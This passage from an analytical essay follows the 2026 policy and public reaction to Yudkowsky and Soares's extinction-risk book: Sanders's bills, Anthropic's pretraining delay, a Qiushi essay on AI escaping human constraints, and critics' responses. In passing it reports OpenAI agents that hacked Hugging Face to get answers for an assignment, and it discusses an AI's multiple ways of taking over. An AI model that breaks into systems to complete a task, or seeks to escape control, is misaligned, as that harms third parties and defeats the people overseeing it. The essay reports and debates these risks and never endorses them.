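American politicians have since taken up parts of the proposal. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. It would have slowed the growth in computing power without stopping anyone from training models in existing centres.

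The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes much closer to what Yudkowsky asked for. Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill, which he co-authored with Representative Greg Casar, on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. It has not become law.

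Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence more broadly than the book does, including systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This lower threshold would stop development earlier, which MIRI also wants, but it would also lead to disputes over whether the law already covers models on sale.

The bill offers some support for Yudkowsky's claim that events can shift opinion. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement referred to one of the year's incidents with OpenAI agents, in which more than a thousand of them hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. The White House responded to the year's incidents very differently. Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) describes a White House lunch on 29 September at which AI executives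 and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment to internal controls. The commitment left audits to the companies' boards and gave no public authority the power to punish anyone.

### Voluntary steps by the companies

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reprints the passage. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

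In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that this wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In the meantime, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

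These figures depend on a speculative model of how AI will speed up its own development, so the exact number of days is unreliable. The reasoning behind them is sound, though: pausing one stage of work at one company does little if the other stages and the other companies carry on. Yudkowsky wants a halt that covers research as well as training, applies in every country able to do that work, and lets outsiders check. Anthropic controls when its own pause starts and ends.

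OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not account for progress outside pretraining. Commitments by developers alone would fall short of Yudkowsky's halt, which needs governments to inspect and enforce.

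Amodei does not want that kind of halt. Earlier in the year he had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. But in the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so even a cautious American slowdown would probably need China's agreement.

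### A warning from China

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning similar to MIRI's. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay adds that no country could manage such risks alone. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version Qiushi published on 27 November, repeats the warning.

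The essay in a party journal suggests that the danger Yudkowsky describes is now an acceptable subject in official Chinese debate, though the essay is not an offer to negotiate. This matters for the treaty because Amodei's argument against stopping, like most arguments for racing, assumes that China would not stop.

However, the essay recommends gradual, flexible cooperation rather than a halt. It also criticizes countries that impose export controls on their own and make rules in small clubs outside the United Nations. MIRI's plan would begin with an agreement between two countries and deny chips to countries that stayed out. China might object less to a club it helped run, but it would have to defend that club to the developing countries whose exclusion the essay condemns.

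## The message, the messenger and the reactions

After about an hour and four minutes, the conversation turned to who might support a treaty. Many people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as job losses. According to the unofficial summary of Hard Fork, Yudkowsky wanted to include them in a coalition but worried that allies with other priorities might distract the movement from preventing extinction.

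### Allies with other reasons

His caution has a practical basis. A worker who fears losing a job might settle for compensation, and residents who object to a data centre get what they want if the company builds it in another town. Neither outcome would slow work on superintelligence. Other opponents of AI want things Yudkowsky isn't asking for. In an exchange Mowshowitz reprinted, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that most worried people he talks to seem more extreme than Yudkowsky and Soares. Some would ban image generators immediately for stealing from artists, whereas MIRI's treaty would let people keep using them.

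Allies can change their priorities, though. Senator Sanders moved from opposing data centres to opposing superintelligence itself within about six months.

A bigger obstacle is that many of these potential allies don't want to join. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes asking at a book talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, why activists who fear extinction seem so disconnected from people protesting against data centres. The audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo commissioned essays from both sides. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, argued that the threat was real, and Marx was to answer the next day.

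Marx's suspicion is reasonable when a company warns about the power of a product it is selling. It applies poorly to Yudkowsky, who wants the law to stop those companies from developing their next models. Members of a coalition can also work together without sharing motives. Someone who wants fewer data centres to protect the local water supply can support the same bill as someone who wants fewer to prevent extinction. They will disagree about a bill that protects the water but doesn't restrict AI training.

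People who want a pause in AI development also quarrel with each other. In an interview with Shapira titled *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, Elmore, who heads the protest group PauseAI US, described her grievances against others in the AI debate, including Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz.

### The "apocalypse cult"

A few minutes later the conversation moved to critics such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who has dismissed fears about AI as unscientific and the work of an "apocalypse cult". According to the summary, Yudkowsky asked for the critics' technical plan for controlling a superintelligence and suggested that they avoid the technical argument because they can't win it.

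This is a good answer to Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, because anyone who proposes to build a dangerous machine should be able to explain how they will control it. It is a poor answer to people who doubt that the machine is coming, because they don't need a plan. Ed Zitron, a writer who regards the AI boom as a bubble, is one of them, and his podcast repeated the cult charge in September 2026. Such critics instead have to explain AI's rapid progress, which has become much harder to do.

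Some people who disagree with Yudkowsky have the beginnings of a plan, though none that an engineer could check. Emmett Shear, a technology executive who endorsed the book but disagrees with Yudkowsky "quite strongly", thinks that giving a superintelligence a fixed goal would be like setting off a bomb. He would give it goals that are stable but not fixed. Yudkowsky replied that a rule for changing goals has the same problem, because if developers get the rule wrong, the AI won't let them fix it. He offered to show formally how Shear's system would "blow up" if Shear could describe it formally. Janus, a pseudonymous writer who studies language models, saw some reason in recent models to expect that developers could succeed without a formal description, but admitted to not understanding why.

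The word "cult" is an insult, but it reflects a serious concern that people in a small community can reinforce each other's confidence until they are far surer than their evidence allows. This might help explain why Yudkowsky is so certain, but it does not explain why people well outside his community are also worried about AI.

### Reactions to the interviews

Mowshowitz listed the Hard Fork episode with the rest of the book's audio coverage and gave no opinion of it. In *What was Hard Fork?*, a farewell written just before the show's final episode in September 2026, Newton (2026), one of the hosts, recalled that Roose's long conversation with an unhinged version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 had brought AI safety into the mainstream and drawn a fair amount of ridicule. He still joked about the danger himself, wondering whether the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had really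 gone rogue or were "simply co-founding a message board".

The two hosts then launched a new podcast, Machine Gods, with the American public broadcaster NPR. According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they promised to take seriously what employees of AI companies say about catastrophic risks, and for the second episode they invited two safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired. But they also said they had "always resisted being doomer journalists", because journalism that makes room only for panic can leave people feeling hopeless. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this problem by telling listeners that hope was not enough and giving them something to do.

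Other interviews on the tour divided listeners. Some who heard Yudkowsky on Ezra Klein's show found him hard to follow, while others thought it was the ideal interview. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked him to stop all public appearances. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. Comments like these come from people who care enough to write them, so they are a poor guide to how the average listener responded. But they do show that some people who share Yudkowsky's concern about AI have doubts about him as a spokesman.

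### Reactions to the book

Reviewers disagreed about whether the book was well written and which half was better. Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the journalist Kelsey Piper found the first half weak and the second stronger, while Timothy Lee, who is sceptical of the central argument, liked the first few chapters best. The journalist Shakeel Hashim agreed with the message but found the style painful to read. John Pressman, who accepts most of the book's individual statements, objected to the parables and wrote that a real, urgent threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time". Mowshowitz likes the style and thinks that what looks like bad writing is often an attempt to prevent misreadings. If so, the same habit may have made Yudkowsky hard to follow on Klein's show, because his attempts to prevent a misreading would sound like digressions to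 listeners who had never come across it.

The New York Times, which had profiled Yudkowsky and interviewed him on a podcast, also published a hostile review. The reviewer complained that the book never defined "intelligence" or "superintelligence". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that the definitions are on pages 20 and 4, respectively.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his doubts about language models, called the book deeply flawed and did not accept its title, but he agreed that alignment is unsolved, that superintelligence might come relatively soon and that governments should be more concerned. One of his objections was that the book's disaster story requires a long chain of unlikely events, whose combined probability is tiny. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the story has backup plans and does not need every step to work. If an AI had ten independent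 ways of taking over, each with a one in five chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 89 per cent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a failed one might alert people in time to stop the rest. Marcus is right that one detailed story is unlikely to come true, but the total risk cannot be judged from the probability of one story.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen recommended the book but thought Yudkowsky and Soares worried about too little. Even if developers managed to control a superintelligence, he expected it to be extremely destabilising at best, because it would do whatever its owners wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to think they would be very glad to face that problem instead.

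### Whether bluntness hurts the cause

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also work on the risks of AI. Mowshowitz reports the views of three of them but disagrees with them all. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, praised Yudkowsky and Soares for plainly saying what they believe. But he thought their proposal was unlikely to happen and distracted from other measures, including more limited bans. Collier also thought such an extreme demand would distract from others. Zach Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, objected mainly to the book's certainty. He wrote that "the evidence for imminent existential risk is far from airtight", and that the book's attitude would blind people to other serious risks. Robinson is also a trustee of the body that helps choose the board of Anthropic, one of the companies Yudkowsky and Soares want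 to stop.

Mowshowitz and Raymond Arnold, whose LessWrong essay *The Title Is Reasonable* defended the book, reply that authors should say what they believe. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, would like to add "probably" to the title, and does not endorse their full demand. But he argues that a striking claim starts a discussion in which people can reject it and still accept a weaker one.

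Several readers, including Marcus and Yglesias, did respond that way. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. But the title also misled people. Yglesias believed the authors gave humanity no chance of survival, which he did not find credible; they actually put the chance at between 0.5 and 2 per cent.

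The appeal to honesty doesn't fully answer MacAskill's question. He had already praised the authors' candour and was asking whether their demand would do any good, since people can say exactly what they believe and still damage their cause.

A blogger writing as Nomads Vagabonds argued that anyone truly alarmed should propose only measures already inside the Overton window, since even a 1 per cent reduction in risk is worth pursuing. Mowshowitz answered that this depends on how much the smaller measures would achieve. As a hypothetical example, suppose a campaign for a modest law has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the law would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That campaign would reduce the risk by half a point on average. Suppose also that a campaign for a halt has only a 2 per cent chance of success, but a halt would remove the risk completely. Someone who puts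 the risk at 98 per cent should expect the second campaign to reduce it by about two points on average, four times as much as the first. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent should expect a reduction of 0.2 points, less than half as much as the first. Much of the disagreement about strategy therefore comes from disagreement about how likely extinction is.

The calculation leaves out how each campaign affects the other. A demand for a halt might make a modest law look reasonable, or it might help opponents portray everyone who wants regulation as an extremist. Mowshowitz admits that opponents will try this, and accuses Andreessen's firm of doing it repeatedly, but thinks they would find or invent an extremist anyway. He points to the abolition of slavery as a demand that succeeded from outside the Overton window, and adds that Communism and Fascism did too. These examples show that radical demands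 can succeed, but not how often, because far fewer people remember the ones that failed.

Caution has not worked especially well either. Earlier in 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Wennerberg complained that Hubinger made this sound like a "fun little factoid". In November Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who had liked most of the book but would tell people to skip its policy section, put the chance of misaligned AI ending normal life within a year at perhaps 20 per cent. He meant that people would be dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting wars and pandemics. Wennerberg thought Shlegeris had buried this under dry qualifications, and gave protesters whose posters read "AI will kill us all" credit for at least being clear.

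Wennerberg's complaint is a good argument for plain speech, but plain speech doesn't require near-certainty. "There is a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone" would also fit on a poster. The critics have a stronger case against the book's certainty than against its demand, because a reader who rejects the 98 per cent figure may stop listening before hearing that a much lower one would justify the same demand.

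### Sales, endorsements and the treaty

The book reached eighth place in Apple's nonfiction chart soon after publication and second in the British one, though sales don't show whether buyers finished the book or agreed with it. In December, MIRI (2025) called the book a New York Times bestseller when launching its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. By the following June, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), the book was on sale in seven other languages, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later in the year. The Mandarin edition may matter most, since the treaty could not work without China.

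Endorsements are better evidence of respectability. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the security expert Bruce Schneier both recommended the book. In their anniversary post of 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien also mention praise from Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, whose politics are very different. This range of support suggests that fear of AI is not yet confined to one party, which would help a treaty get through the Senate. The three also report that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January, which brought it to legislators' attention but did not commit any of them to vote for its proposals.

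It is harder to tell whether the book changed what the public thought about. In 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast with Soares as its guest, started from the premise that people had moved on from the subject and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Attention surged that September. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) traces this to Jacob Coxon, who announced on 9 September that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction, and to AI chief executives who then called for a slowdown. The timing suggests that insiders and events moved the public more than the book did. The book probably helped its authors use the renewed attention, since Zeteo turned to Soares within a week.

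Yudkowsky measures success by whether there is an effective treaty. The book has not succeeded by that standard, because the United States and China have not signed one. The authors marked the anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies, "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", and asked readers to send them to friends.
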